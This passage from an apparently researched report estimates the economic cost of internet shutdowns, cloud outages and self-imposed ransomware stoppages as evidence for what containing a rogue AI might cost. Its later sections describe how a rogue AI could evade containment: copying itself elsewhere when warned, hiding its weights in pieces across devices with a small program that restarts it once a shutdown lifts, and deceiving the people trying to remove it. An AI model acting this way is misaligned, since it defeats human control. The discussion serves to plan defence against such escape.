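At $34.5 million a day, the 87 days of the second shutdown would have cost $3.0 billion, or 0.8% of the assumed annual GDP. At $120 million a day, they would have cost $10.5 billion, or 2.9%. Both totals assume that the daily cost stayed constant, but some firms must have found workarounds in that time and others closed for good. Porter (2026), in *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout*, writes that the shutdown destroyed businesses, and the guild official warned that about a fifth of digital companies' staff faced layoffs.

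None of these estimates separates the cost of the shutdown from the cost of the war. A carpet seller in Isfahan may have lost sales in March because foreign buyers couldn't reach her website, because an airport had closed, or because her customers had fled the bombing. Kolahi called the loss self-inflicted and independent of the war, but TRT Haber reports no calculation to support this. COST can't account for the war because it uses annual statistics, and it produced the same estimate of $37.4 million in January and in June.

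The minister's January estimate predates the war, so it is a better guide to the cost of the shutdown alone. But the currency was already collapsing, and protests in which thousands of people died had spread to all 31 provinces. If he derived the figure from observed sales, it includes some of the damage they caused.

### Egypt, Afghanistan and Kashmir

Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones during the protests of early 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the loss at about $90 million over five days, or $18 million a day. According to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011), the blocked services made up roughly 3–4% of economic output. The OECD seems to have multiplied this share by a day's GDP, so the $90 million is another accounting estimate and doesn't show that the economy shrank by that much.

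The OECD described its $90 million estimate as a minimum for the lost revenue of telephone and internet services. The estimate leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres, according to the OECD's wording in CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011).

In June 2026, COST's estimate for a day offline in Egypt was $125.1 million, according to Iran Press News, about seven times the OECD's daily figure. Egypt's economy has grown and moved online since 2011, and COST includes more kinds of loss. But COST's estimate for Egypt is more than three times its estimate for Iran, and Egypt's economy is far less than three times as large. The difference between the two countries' estimates must come largely from the calculator's measure of how digital each economy is, which is its least certain input.

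Afghanistan's shutdown was shorter and more complete. The Taliban authorities cut the national fibre network at 5 p.m. on 29 September 2025, and people had no internet, mobile calls or text messages for 48 hours, according to the United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025). Some phone companies told their customers in advance, but the authorities gave no public warning.

AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes paralysed banks, grounded planes and chaotic hospitals. Nearly 800 lorries got stuck at one crossing on the Iranian border, where food began to spoil and medical supplies were delayed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Afghanistan grinds to a halt as Taliban cuts off internet* (2025). The Diplomat's *Afghanistan's Digital Blackout* (2025) reports that customs offices stopped collecting revenue and ministries paid staff late. Afghan traders in the Pakistani city of Peshawar told Arab News (2025) that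 the cut had also thrown their businesses into disarray.

At Deloitte's rate for poorly connected countries, 40 million Afghans would together lose only about $5 million over two days. That rate leaves out the effects of grounded aircraft and hospitals that can't phone their doctors, which is a good reason to distrust low estimates for any shutdown that also takes down the telephone network.

Exemptions made a large difference in the weeks before the national cut, when the Taliban cut fibre connections in several provinces. Banking in Mazar-i-Sharif came to a standstill until local officials exempted the banks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Internet shutdown pushes Afghanistan's banking to the brink* (2025). In Kandahar, the authorities restored direct links for government offices, banks and customs posts but left most people offline, according to Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown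 in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025).

Kashmir was offline for much longer. India cut Kashmir's communications in August 2019 as it revoked the region's autonomy, and the shutdown had lasted 135 days when The Next Web's *India's internet shutdowns have cost its businesses billions of dollars* appeared. The Internet Society's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy* attributes 500,000 job losses to the shutdown, many of them among textile workers. But India also imposed a curfew and made mass arrests, and people who couldn't leave home would have lost work even with a good connection, so the figure is best read as the job losses from the whole crackdown.

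The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce put telecom companies' losses at $480,000–600,000 a day. The Next Web cites a general estimate for India that works out to $8 million a day for each telecom region, at least 13 times as much. Kashmir is smaller than most of these regions, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

The research institute ICRIER estimated that 16,315 hours of shutdowns across India between 2012 and 2017 cost $3.04 billion, according to IndiaSpend's *Internet Shutdowns Over 6 Years Cost India 1.2 Times Budget For Swachh*. That is about $186,000 an hour. Like Deloitte, ICRIER modelled its total by applying an estimated link between internet use and output to each shutdown.

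### Studies of actual activity

The most direct measurement comes from a one-day shutdown in the Indian state of Rajasthan. On 26 September 2021, local governments cut mobile internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. to prevent cheating in a teachers' exam. Fewer than 4% of India's internet subscribers had a wired connection, so for most people this was a blackout. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023), in *Free Discontinuity Regression*, estimated the effect from the location signals that phone apps send:

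1. They divided the area into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres and compared the number of signals in each with the average for the same hours on the three previous Sundays.
2. An algorithm searched for lines where the number dropped sharply from one square to the next. These lines marked the real edge of the shutdown, which differed from the official orders.
3. They repeated the analysis on a coarser grid, using only signals from within 150 metres of some 108,000 shops, offices and industrial sites, and measured the drop at the edge.

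Activity near businesses fell by about 35% in the east of the shutdown area. The estimate for the west was 60%, but the data there were sparse. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke multiplied the 35% by 0.7 to estimate that economic activity fell by about 25%. If that is right, the loss was roughly seven times the share of GDP that Iran's minister reported.

The comparison with neighbouring areas on the same day is a strength because it controls for anything that affected all of northern India. The conversion to economic activity is much weaker. The 0.7 is a correlation between people's movements and GDP, so it measures how closely the two move together, not how much GDP falls when movement does. Movement data also treat a customer who visits a shop but can't pay by phone as normal activity, and a clerk who does the day's paperwork at home as a loss.

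The shutdown also disrupted the phone data used to measure its effect. Only about a quarter of the usual signals survived, from apps that stored a phone's satellite position and sent it later. If the phones that kept reporting belonged to unusual people, or ran unusual apps, part of the 35% may be a fall in reporting. The exam also complicates the estimate because it moved hundreds of thousands of candidates around Rajasthan on the same day. One area inside the state stayed connected, which allows a partial check, but it lies in the north-west, near the region with the poorest data.

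Gunsilius and Van Dijcke found no rebound the next day, which suggests that people didn't just postpone their shopping by a day. Some may still have caught up later in the week. The 25% is probably a high estimate for a short blackout in a place where people pay by phone.

A Pakistani estimate is more than 40 times lower. The Pakistan Institute of Development Economics calculated that a day without internet costs 1.3 billion rupees, or 0.57% of the country's average daily GDP, according to The Express Tribune's *Economy hit by internet shutdown* (2023). The report focuses on online services and freelancers, so much of the difference may come from counting only people who work online, whereas the Rajasthan study also tried to include small local shops.

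The closest evidence for a rich country comes from Italy's 2023 ban on a single AI service, ChatGPT. The ban cut the output of Italian programmers by around 50% for two days and had no detectable effect after that, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The study compared the activity of over 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Searches for VPNs rose sharply after the ban, so output probably recovered because people got round it. If a developer suspended a model everywhere, a VPN would not help, and programmers would have to switch to a different model.

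There is less evidence from firms' own accounts. The Internet Society combined its shutdown records with data on nearly 21,000 startups in 170 countries from 2016 to 2021, and found that 2.2% more of them reported losses in years with a shutdown. This figure doesn't measure how large the losses were, and countries often have other troubles in the years when they cut the internet, which may explain some of the increase.

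Other researchers have used national statistics and satellite images. Tagat and Sallick (2024), in *The Price of Disruption*, assembled data on GDP, trade, industrial turnover, employment and night-time light to study Senegal's 2023 shutdowns. Unrest also affects all of these measures. Adhya (2026), in *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, found that religious riots in India reduced night-time light by about 20% in the following year, which is enough to hide the effect of a shutdown lasting a few days. Adhya also found that riots did somewhat more damage where mobile internet was faster. If fast connections help riots spread, a shutdown might prevent some losses while causing others, and a study of total output alone would measure only the net effect.

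### What would be different with a rogue AI

Most of these cases come from countries where people earn much less than in the United States or Europe and can more easily switch to cash. COST's estimate for Uganda's national blackout in January 2026 was $3.8 million a day, according to Context, or about 8 cents for each of some 50 million people. The figure for Iran is about 40 cents. A rich country would lose far more per person and probably a larger share of its GDP, although its big firms can better afford backup systems. Iran's figure of 3–4% is therefore more likely too low than too high for a full blackout in a rich economy.

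Rajasthan's districts announced their shutdown days ahead, which gave shopkeepers time to stock up on small change. A government facing a rogue AI could hardly do the same, because a public warning might reach the AI and give it time to copy itself elsewhere. Afghanistan's sudden shutdown is therefore the better precedent. The first hours would be unusually expensive because aircraft would already be in the air and lorries on the road.

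Exemptions would be harder to grant in a shutdown meant to stop an AI. The Taliban could reconnect banks without defeating the purpose of their order, since a bank's payment link does little to spread what they called vice, but an AI could use that link to reach other computers. Cutting only the foreign links and leaving a domestic network like Iran's running might work if every copy of the AI were abroad, but copies already inside the country could keep spreading over that network. The government would then have to choose between a cheaper shutdown that might fail and one that costs more than any of the Iranian estimates.

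People in these cases could also use connections in countries that were still online. Residents of Herat and Kandahar travelled to border towns to pick up Iranian and Pakistani signals, according to AFP, and Italian programmers could connect through other countries. If the whole region were offline, neither would work, and a factory could not replace a missing supplier with one across the border. The OECD warned in 2011 that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies, which would doubt that its networks were reliable. That loss might be smaller if many countries disconnected together to stop the same AI, because investors would have less reason to avoid any one of them.

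## What do cloud and network outages show about rich economies?

Highly connected countries have rarely ordered national blackouts, so accidental outages are the best evidence of what a shutdown would cost them. Four recent cases each resemble a different kind of shutdown. An AWS failure in October 2025 resembled closing a cloud region, and a faulty software update in July 2024 had much the same effect as an order to disable individual computers. The failure of the Canadian carrier Rogers in July 2022 cut off about a quarter of the country's connectivity, as a partial blackout might. A fire in South Korea in September 2025 disabled a single government data centre.

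Published loss figures measure different things. Insured loss is what insurers expect to pay out. Company loss is the revenue firms miss plus their extra expenses, and economy-wide loss is the output the whole country loses. If a stranded passenger buys a ticket from a rival airline, the first airline loses a sale, but the economy may lose almost nothing.

### A cloud region fails

AWS's region in northern Virginia is the largest cloud region in the world. It began to fail at 2:48 a.m. local time on 20 October 2025, and the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to two automated programs that updated the same address records at the same time and together deleted the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers corrected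 it by hand, which took just over two and a half hours.

The rest of the region took almost 12 more hours to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it jammed when it tried to re-register them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers held back new requests and restarted parts of the system until the backlog cleared. Customers' existing servers kept running throughout, but for hours customers couldn't reliably start new ones.

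Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that the outage cost American companies $500–650 million. About 30% of the more than 7,000 online service providers that Parametrix monitors had some disruption that day. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has an interest in high figures, and it gives no calculation that others could check.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and caused insured losses of $38–581 million, probably near the low end. The low end is 6–8% of Parametrix's estimate of companies' losses, which is plausible because most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage.

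Two much larger estimates also circulated. Built In's *AWS Went Down — and Took the Internet With It* cites unnamed experts who thought the global cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to believe because the entire American economy produces only about $80 billion a day. Tenscope, a design agency, estimated that eight large companies lost $75 million an hour in total. ConsumerAffairs' *Massive AWS outage snarls the internet overnight* gives Amazon's share as $72,831,050 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to $638 billion, which matches Amazon's total sales in 2024, so Tenscope seems to have assumed that Amazon sold nothing during the outage.

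Parametrix's estimate is the most useful of these, but it probably understates the cost of deliberately shutting down a region, because a government that cut power to the data centres would also stop the servers that kept running during the October outage.

### Computers that need repair by hand

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download a corrected file, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

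Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft. About 125 of them lost a total of $5.4 billion in the outage, an average of $44 million each. The total combines lost revenue and added expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix's figure leaves out smaller firms, foreign firms and knock-on losses at other companies, so companies' worldwide losses were almost certainly higher.

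Losses varied greatly between industries. All six airlines on the list were hit, and together they lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days of their average revenue. An airline can lose more than a day's revenue because cancelled flights leave aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, and it has to pay for refunds and hotels. Only about six of the 130 manufacturers were hit. They lost $6 million each, about 8% of an average-sized manufacturer's daily revenue. A factory may still be able to run its machines when its office computers are down.

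Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion, more than any other industry. But Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) also reports that they are less exposed when a large cloud platform fails. Hospitals would therefore probably suffer more from a search for hijacked computers in their own buildings than from the closure of a cloud region.

Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of this loss. Parametrix put the insured share at 10–20% of the total, or $0.54–1.08 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion and CyberCube $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2024). CyberCube thought this might still be the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance, CIO Dive reported.

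### A national carrier goes down

Rogers lost its mobile, internet and home telephone services at 4:58 a.m. on Friday 8 July 2022. Its staff had deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers, the machines that direct network traffic. The resulting flood of routing data crashed the core of the network within minutes. The outage lasted 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review.

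The staff repairing the network also depended on it. They couldn't reach the routers remotely or easily talk to each other, so Rogers sent people to the sites, along with SIM cards from rival carriers. It took them about 14 hours to find the cause.

The outage also affected people who weren't Rogers customers. Interac, which handles debit card payments and bank transfers across Canada, relied on Rogers and lost both services. According to the City of Toronto's *Rogers Communications July 2022 Outage Impact*, police forces said Rogers users had trouble calling 911, and staff at the city's care homes lost access to the electronic health records of more than 2,600 residents.

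Adam Shine, an analyst at National Bank, estimated the cost to the Canadian economy at $142 million. BNN Bloomberg's *Rogers pledges five-day credits as Bay Street weighs outage impact* (2022) describes how he got there:

1. NetBlocks' COST calculator gave a loss of nearly $570 million if all of Canada's networks were down for 19 hours.
2. Rogers accounted for 25% of the country's connectivity.
3. A quarter of $570 million is about $142 million.

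The same method gives about $194 million for the 26 hours that Xona Partners reports. The shorter duration is hard to defend because almost 17 hours into the outage, traffic was still only about 17.5% of its level a day earlier (Cloudflare, 2022).

Multiplying by 25% assumes that a quarter of the connections carries a quarter of the economic activity. This understates the loss, because Interac's failure disrupted debit payments at shops on every network. COST also treats postponed sales as lost, which overstates the loss, because many customers presumably bought what they needed on Saturday or Sunday. Nobody seems to have measured either error.

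Rogers also gave its customers about $150 million in credits. The sum is close to Shine's estimate only by coincidence, because it equals five days of service fees and doesn't measure what customers lost. Toronto's officials used both figures to estimate the damage to their city, which came to $12 million based on the credits and $28 million based on the model. They concluded that an accurate figure wasn't feasible.

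NetBlocks's COST calculator estimated that a complete Canadian shutdown would cost about $718 million a day (Reevely, 2022, *Rogers leaves massive service outage unexplained*). The press reports don't specify whether these are Canadian or US dollars. The estimate is roughly 9% of a day's GDP if they are Canadian and 12% if they are American, compared with 3.7% in COST's estimate for Iran. This gap isn't independent evidence that richer countries lose more, because COST assumes that more digital economies lose more.

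### A government data centre burns

The South Korean outage was partly a deliberate shutdown. At about 8:15 p.m. on 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon. Between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, staff switched off all the systems in the building. This timeline comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The fire destroyed 96 systems, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Staff also switched off another 551 that hadn't burned.

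The government first counted 647 affected systems. It corrected the number to 709 after restoring the system it used to track the others, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. By 9 October, 12 days after the shutdown, 27% were working again. Most of the systems still off had not burned, but dust had settled on equipment near the fire, and one neighbouring server room had no power until 11 October. The last systems came back on 30 December, after 95 days.

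Citizens had trouble with postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and bookings for cremations, and companies couldn't use the state's procurement site, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Civil servants permanently lost the files on their shared drive, which had no backup. The centre had no second copies of its systems running at another site that could take over at once.

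The known cost is the 178.2 billion won (about $125 million) that the government released from its reserves for recovery, mostly to buy new equipment. That figure doesn't measure the damage to the economy, and GDP wouldn't capture much of that damage either, because statisticians value public services largely by what they cost to provide. A civil servant who can't open her files still draws her salary, so measured output hardly changes, and new servers count as investment.

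### Loss per hour and per user

The table compares the four cases, with all rates calculated from the figures above. The CrowdStrike rate assumes losses were spread over three days, because repairs took several days and recovery times varied.

| Case | Length | What the estimate covers | Total | Per hour | Per user, organisation or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | 14.5 hours | Loss to American companies | $500–650 million | $34–45 million | $7,000–9,000 per organisation |
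| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Several days | Loss to Fortune 500 companies | $5.4 billion | $75 million | $44 million per company |
| Rogers, 2022 | 19 hours, as modelled | Economy-wide loss | $142 million | $7.5 million | $12 per customer |
| South Korea, 2025 | 95 days | Government recovery spending | $125 million | $55,000 | $176,000 per system |

The rows aren't directly comparable. A Rogers customer might be one person with a phone, while the average company in the CrowdStrike row has billions of dollars in revenue. The AWS figure per organisation is also somewhat too low, because it is an American loss divided by a worldwide count of organisations.

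It isn't clear how many people the AWS outage affected. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received over 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies, according to the Salina Post (2025). But one person can file several reports, and most people who notice a problem probably don't report it.

Timing explains some of the variation. The worst phase of the AWS outage ended before 6 a.m. on the American east coast, when most offices and shops were closed. Parametrix found that the later phase most harmed firms with busy mornings, such as those in transport and share trading, because they couldn't start extra servers to meet demand. The loss would have been larger, possibly much larger, if the region had failed at 10 a.m.

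People also found substitutes, mostly by using networks that hadn't failed. Reevely reports that at a comics convention in Montreal, a trader whose card terminal still worked took payments for the next table and promised to settle up at the end of the day. Toronto handed out more than 75 backup phones and hotspots on other networks, and some of its vaccination clinics kept records by hand. South Korean officials used private messaging apps while their email was down.

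The damage spread through shared dependencies. Some of AWS's global services rely on northern Virginia, so some customers in other regions temporarily couldn't log in. An official who closed one region would be unlikely to know in advance which firms elsewhere would also lose service.

Having to repair machines by hand mainly makes an outage last longer. AWS's engineers could correct one record and bring back the database for everyone, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to visit many machines. Parametrix found that industries with many physical computers recovered more slowly than those that ran on cloud servers. If a government had to check every hospital or bank computer for a hidden copy of an AI, the work would be much more like the CrowdStrike repair.

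### How insurers model a longer failure

None of these outages took a major cloud provider offline for several days. Insurers worry about such an event because thousands of their customers would claim at once. CyberCube sells software that estimates what a cloud failure would do to all the policies an insurer has sold. In outline, a model of this kind works as follows:

1. Record which companies depend on which provider and region, and which have a working copy elsewhere.
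2. Choose how long the failure lasts and which services it takes down.
3. Estimate each company's lost income and extra expenses for every hour offline.
4. Apply the terms of each policy, such as the waiting period before cover begins and the maximum payout.
5. Add up the payments.

Under these policy terms, the insured share of the loss changes with the length of the outage. Suppose a company loses $100,000 for every hour offline. Its policy covers only the hours after a 10-hour waiting period and pays at most $5 million.

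| Length of outage | Company's loss | Insurer pays | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $0.8 million | Nothing | 0% |
| 14.5 hours | $1.45 million | $0.45 million | 31% |
| 3 days | $7.2 million | $5 million | 69% |
| 10 days | $24 million | $5 million | 21% |

An analyst therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert insured losses into company losses. Parametrix's 10–20% figure describes large companies, which typically bear much of a loss themselves and buy coverage with low limits relative to their potential outage losses. Many small companies with a short outage would receive nothing from insurance. They also get little from the provider because, as Coyer and Alafriz (2025) point out in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, they have hardly any power to negotiate better contracts.

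At the October outage's rate of $34–45 million an hour, closing the northern Virginia region for three days would cost American companies roughly $2.5–3.2 billion. That is a little over 1% of what the American economy produces in three days, although company losses and GDP aren't strictly comparable. The hourly rate is probably too low for a complete closure, because in October existing servers kept running and the worst hours fell at night. Some firms would reduce their losses by moving their work to other regions within three days, but only if they had copies of their data there and those regions had enough spare servers.

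Multiplying this figure by the number of regions would underestimate the cost of a whole provider failing, because losses would rise faster than the number of regions closed. A firm with copies of its systems in Virginia and Oregon loses little if only one region fails, but may lose everything if both do. AWS has 38% of the cloud infrastructure market, according to a Gartner figure quoted by CBS News, so its rivals would be unlikely to have room for all its customers at short notice.

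### How outages mislead

Outages happen without warning, which makes them more expensive than a well-planned shutdown. Operators who know a shutdown is coming can save their data and switch machines off in a safe order. They also know why the service is down, whereas Rogers' engineers spent more than half of the outage looking for the cause. A government facing a rogue AI could probably warn a few operators at most.

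Company losses also overstate the harm to the economy, especially in short outages, because many customers buy from a competitor or buy later.

Outages also cost less than a deliberate shutdown would for other reasons. In an outage, engineers restore each part of the service as soon as it works. After a deliberate shutdown, they would have to wait until someone was confident that the AI was gone, as organisations do when they disconnect themselves after a hack. Repairs would also be harder. Rogers could borrow SIM cards from its rivals, but in a national blackout the rivals would be offline too.

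Parametrix's estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude for the closure of one cloud region for less than a day, and is more likely too low than too high. The outages are a much weaker guide to the cost of a national blackout. Shine's method implies that the loss would have been four times as large if every Canadian carrier had failed. The true loss would almost certainly have been more than four times what Rogers' failure actually cost, because the trader in Montreal would have had no neighbour with a working terminal.

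## How long would systems stay off, and what does restarting cost?

The total cost of a shutdown depends on its daily cost and how long it lasts. The length of a shutdown to stop a rogue AI would depend mostly on how long it took to remove the AI and become confident that it was gone. Organisations that have switched off their own computers to stop hackers faced a similar problem on a smaller scale, and most needed weeks to restore service.

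### Why the AI has to be gone first

Gruetzemacher argues that authorities have to finish neutralising the AI before they lift containment, because restoring service too early lets the threat return. Suppose a government cuts off a region for two days and one copy of the AI survives on a server there. Once the network is back, the copy can spread again and the government needs a second shutdown. The region has borne the cost of two days offline for little more than a delay, and the AI may have learned from its first failed attempt.

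How long systems would stay off depends on the type of incident. In an accidental loss of control, many automated systems set each other off, much as trading programs can in a stock market crash. Cutting the connections between them may end the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends measures that operators can reset quickly. If an AI is actively resisting people, the measures need to stay in place until someone has verified that it is gone.

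Even then, authorities may be able to swap an expensive measure for a cheaper one. Gruetzemacher suggests that if they had cut the power, they could disable the networks and then turn the power back on. Homes would have heat and light again while the AI stayed cut off.

### Hidden copies and imperfect checks

A copy that isn't running is hard to find. In Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, the AI hides its weights in pieces on many people's devices and leaves behind a program that reads the news. When the program finds signs that authorities are lifting the shutdown, it restarts the AI. The program could be very small, so inspectors would be much more likely to miss it than a complete model, whose weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. An AI that was contained but still running might also deceive the people trying to remove it.

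Some invented numbers show how this could prolong a shutdown. Suppose a region has 10,000 servers, 100 of which hold a hidden copy of the AI, and inspectors can check 500 servers a day. If a server holds a copy, a check finds it 99% of the time.

1. The first round of checks takes 20 days and misses one copy on average. The chance that at least one copy survives is 63%.
2. A second round takes another 20 days. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the chance of a survivor falls to about 1%.

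The second assumption is the doubtful one, because a copy that fooled the first check would probably fool an identical second check. Inspectors would need a different method and perhaps different tools. They also wouldn't know that there were 100 copies to begin with, so they would find it hard to decide when to stop looking.

Software might speed up the search. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, for an AI built to find and remove the rogue one. This AI would probably need as much freedom to act as its target, so it would be a second system to worry about. Vermeer also proposes programs that multiply quickly and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, but doubts they would win. Both ideas are hypothetical, so a government couldn't count on either to shorten a shutdown today.

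The alternative is to replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks new network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but doubts anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. For a single site, replacement could be cheaper. A firm that loses $1 million a day offline would be better off spending $2 million on new machines than waiting a week for an inspection. Replacing equipment across a whole country would be far harder, because every owner would be ordering from the same few manufacturers at once. Owners would also have to move their old data to the new machines without copying the AI too.

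### Organisations that switched themselves off

The closest measured cases are ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. Victims lost money both from the damage the intruders did and from switching off healthy systems as a precaution. Only the second loss corresponds to the cost of a deliberate shutdown.

| Organisation | Main stoppage | Return to normal | Cost figure |
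|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 5 days | About 8 days after the attack | Ransom of $4.4 million, wider loss not included |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | All computer systems, restored in stages | About 4 months | At least €100 million |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | 37 days of production | About 11 weeks | £1.9 billion across the British economy |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | 46 days of online sales | Months | £300 million of profit |
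| Co-op, 2025 | About 2 weeks of back-office systems | Longer for deliveries to stores | £80 million of profit in half a year |

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. On 7 May 2021 the company discovered ransomware in its business computers and stopped the pipeline. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May, and operations were back to normal a few days later. Many filling stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying, so the ransom was probably a small part of the total cost.

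Colonial attributed the stoppage of its industrial equipment to the serious effect of the computer outages, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyberattacks (Wells, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK*). If that explanation is right, some of the stoppage would have happened even if Colonial had taken no precautions. People often describe the whole stoppage as a precaution, since nobody had found the attackers in the pipeline's controls.

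Ireland's Health Service Executive switched off all its computer systems on 14 May 2021, after ransomware had begun encrypting them. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. Six days later the criminals handed over the decryption key for free, but staff needed until September to restore nearly all the servers and applications. They had to decrypt, clean and check machines before reconnecting them, so the time spent on precaution can't be separated from the time spent on repair. Paul Reid, the service's chief executive at the time, put the cost at €100 million or more.

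### Jaguar Land Rover

Hackers attacked the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) at the end of August 2025. The company first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide, according to JLR (2025). Its British factories stopped on 1 September and restarted in stages from 8 October. Production returned to normal only by mid-November, and distributing the cars around the world took additional time, according to JLR (2026).

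JLR recorded £196 million of costs from the incident in the quarter to September and another £64 million in the next quarter. Car Dealer Magazine understands that the first sum covers things like consultants but not lost sales. The CMC's estimate of £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion, covers more than 5,000 organisations. It is much higher because it includes lost production at JLR and its suppliers, as well as losses at dealers. Virtually all of it comes from disruption to operations rather than stolen data.

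The CMC may have overestimated how long the disruption would last. It thought full recovery might not come until January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. JLR says it reached normal production at least six weeks earlier. The CMC also warned that the loss could be higher if the attack had seriously affected factory equipment.

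If the CMC's estimate is right, £1.9 billion is best treated as an upper limit on what it cost JLR to shut down its systems as a precaution. JLR says it initiated the stoppage, but the hackers might have disabled the same factories if the systems had stayed on, and JLR has published nothing that shows how much damage they could have done.

JLR's sales figures also give some idea of how much output was lost and how much was deferred. From October to December, the company supplied 43% fewer cars to dealers than a year earlier, but sales to customers fell by only 25%, presumably because dealers were selling existing stock. If most of the missing output had only been postponed, deliveries should have risen above their usual level once the factories recovered. From January to March, they were still 14.5% lower than a year earlier.

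That doesn't prove that the sales were gone for good, because American tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the end of older Jaguar models were also reducing sales. JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million. JLR (2026) lists these other causes alongside the attack, without estimating how much each contributed to the fall.

### Did disconnecting early help the Co-op?

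In April 2025, hackers attacked two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op, within about a week of each other. Both switched off some of their own systems, but the Co-op recovered faster.

The attackers entered M&S on 17 April by impersonating a user of its systems. The company noticed them two days later, its chairman Archie Norman told MPs, according to a transcript published by Beyond the Vote. It shut down systems as a defence and stopped online sales on 25 April. It resumed online orders on 10 June, according to Pinsent Masons.

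M&S expected to lose £300 million of profit before insurance. Norman estimated that every week without online sales cost £10 million in profit, which comes to about £66 million for the whole closure. More than three-quarters of the loss must have come from other causes, presumably including the stores' reliance on manual work and the slow recovery after 10 June. When Norman gave evidence on 8 July, the online shop had reopened, but the automated warehouse that supplies it had not.

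It is hard to blame most of this on M&S's decision to switch off healthy systems as a precaution. More than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack, but Norman said that once an intruder has had any success, a company has to rebuild for weeks, whatever it does next. M&S would have had to rebuild the damaged systems even if it had left the others running.

The Co-op noticed its intruders within minutes. Rob Elsey, its head of digital technology, described what happened next in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025):

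1. On Friday 25 April, a criminal who had impersonated an employee began misusing that person's account. The Co-op's defences restricted the account, and by Sunday staff had limited remote access to the network.
2. The following Thursday, staff saw software inside the network trying to contact a website run by hackers, probably to download ransomware. The Co-op blocked the attempts.
3. Computers in that part of the network were making about 4,000 contacts with websites every minute, and staff couldn't be sure that their list of dangerous sites was complete. They therefore cut off all communication from that part.
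4. The block stayed on for about a week while staff rebuilt roughly 40 key machines. Service returned after around 14 days.

In the third step, the Co-op stopped thousands of harmless connections because it couldn't rule out that one was dangerous. A government would face the same problem on a larger scale.

Hackers who claimed responsibility for both attacks told the BBC that the Co-op had narrowly avoided being locked out of its computers (*'They yanked their own plug'*). Criminals aren't reliable witnesses, but Elsey also said the company had prevented the ransomware. Disconnecting early probably helped the Co-op by stopping the attack before it could encrypt anything.

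The Co-op may also have recovered faster for several other reasons. It detected the attack sooner, and its network was already divided into separate zones, so its shops could keep taking card payments. M&S's older systems were closely connected, which made it easier for an intruder to move between them. S&P Global also mentions the Co-op's limited exposure to online sales, whereas M&S sold a third of its clothing and home goods online. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

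Early disconnection was still expensive. Secure Blink, a security vendor, reported that the Co-op lost £206 million in revenue and £80 million in operating profit in the first half of the year. Average daily spending at the Co-op fell 11% in the first 30 days, compared with 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. The Co-op also disconnected too late to protect the personal data of its 6.5 million members.

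The CMC put the combined cost of the two attacks at £270–440 million, mostly from lost sales, as Security Affairs reports. This includes losses at suppliers and franchisees, so it isn't directly comparable with the retailers' own profit figures. The CMC published the estimate in June, before anyone knew how long full recovery would take.

### What has to come back first

Restarting a large computer system happens in a certain order, because most of its parts depend on others. After a shutdown aimed at a rogue AI, the main steps would be roughly these:

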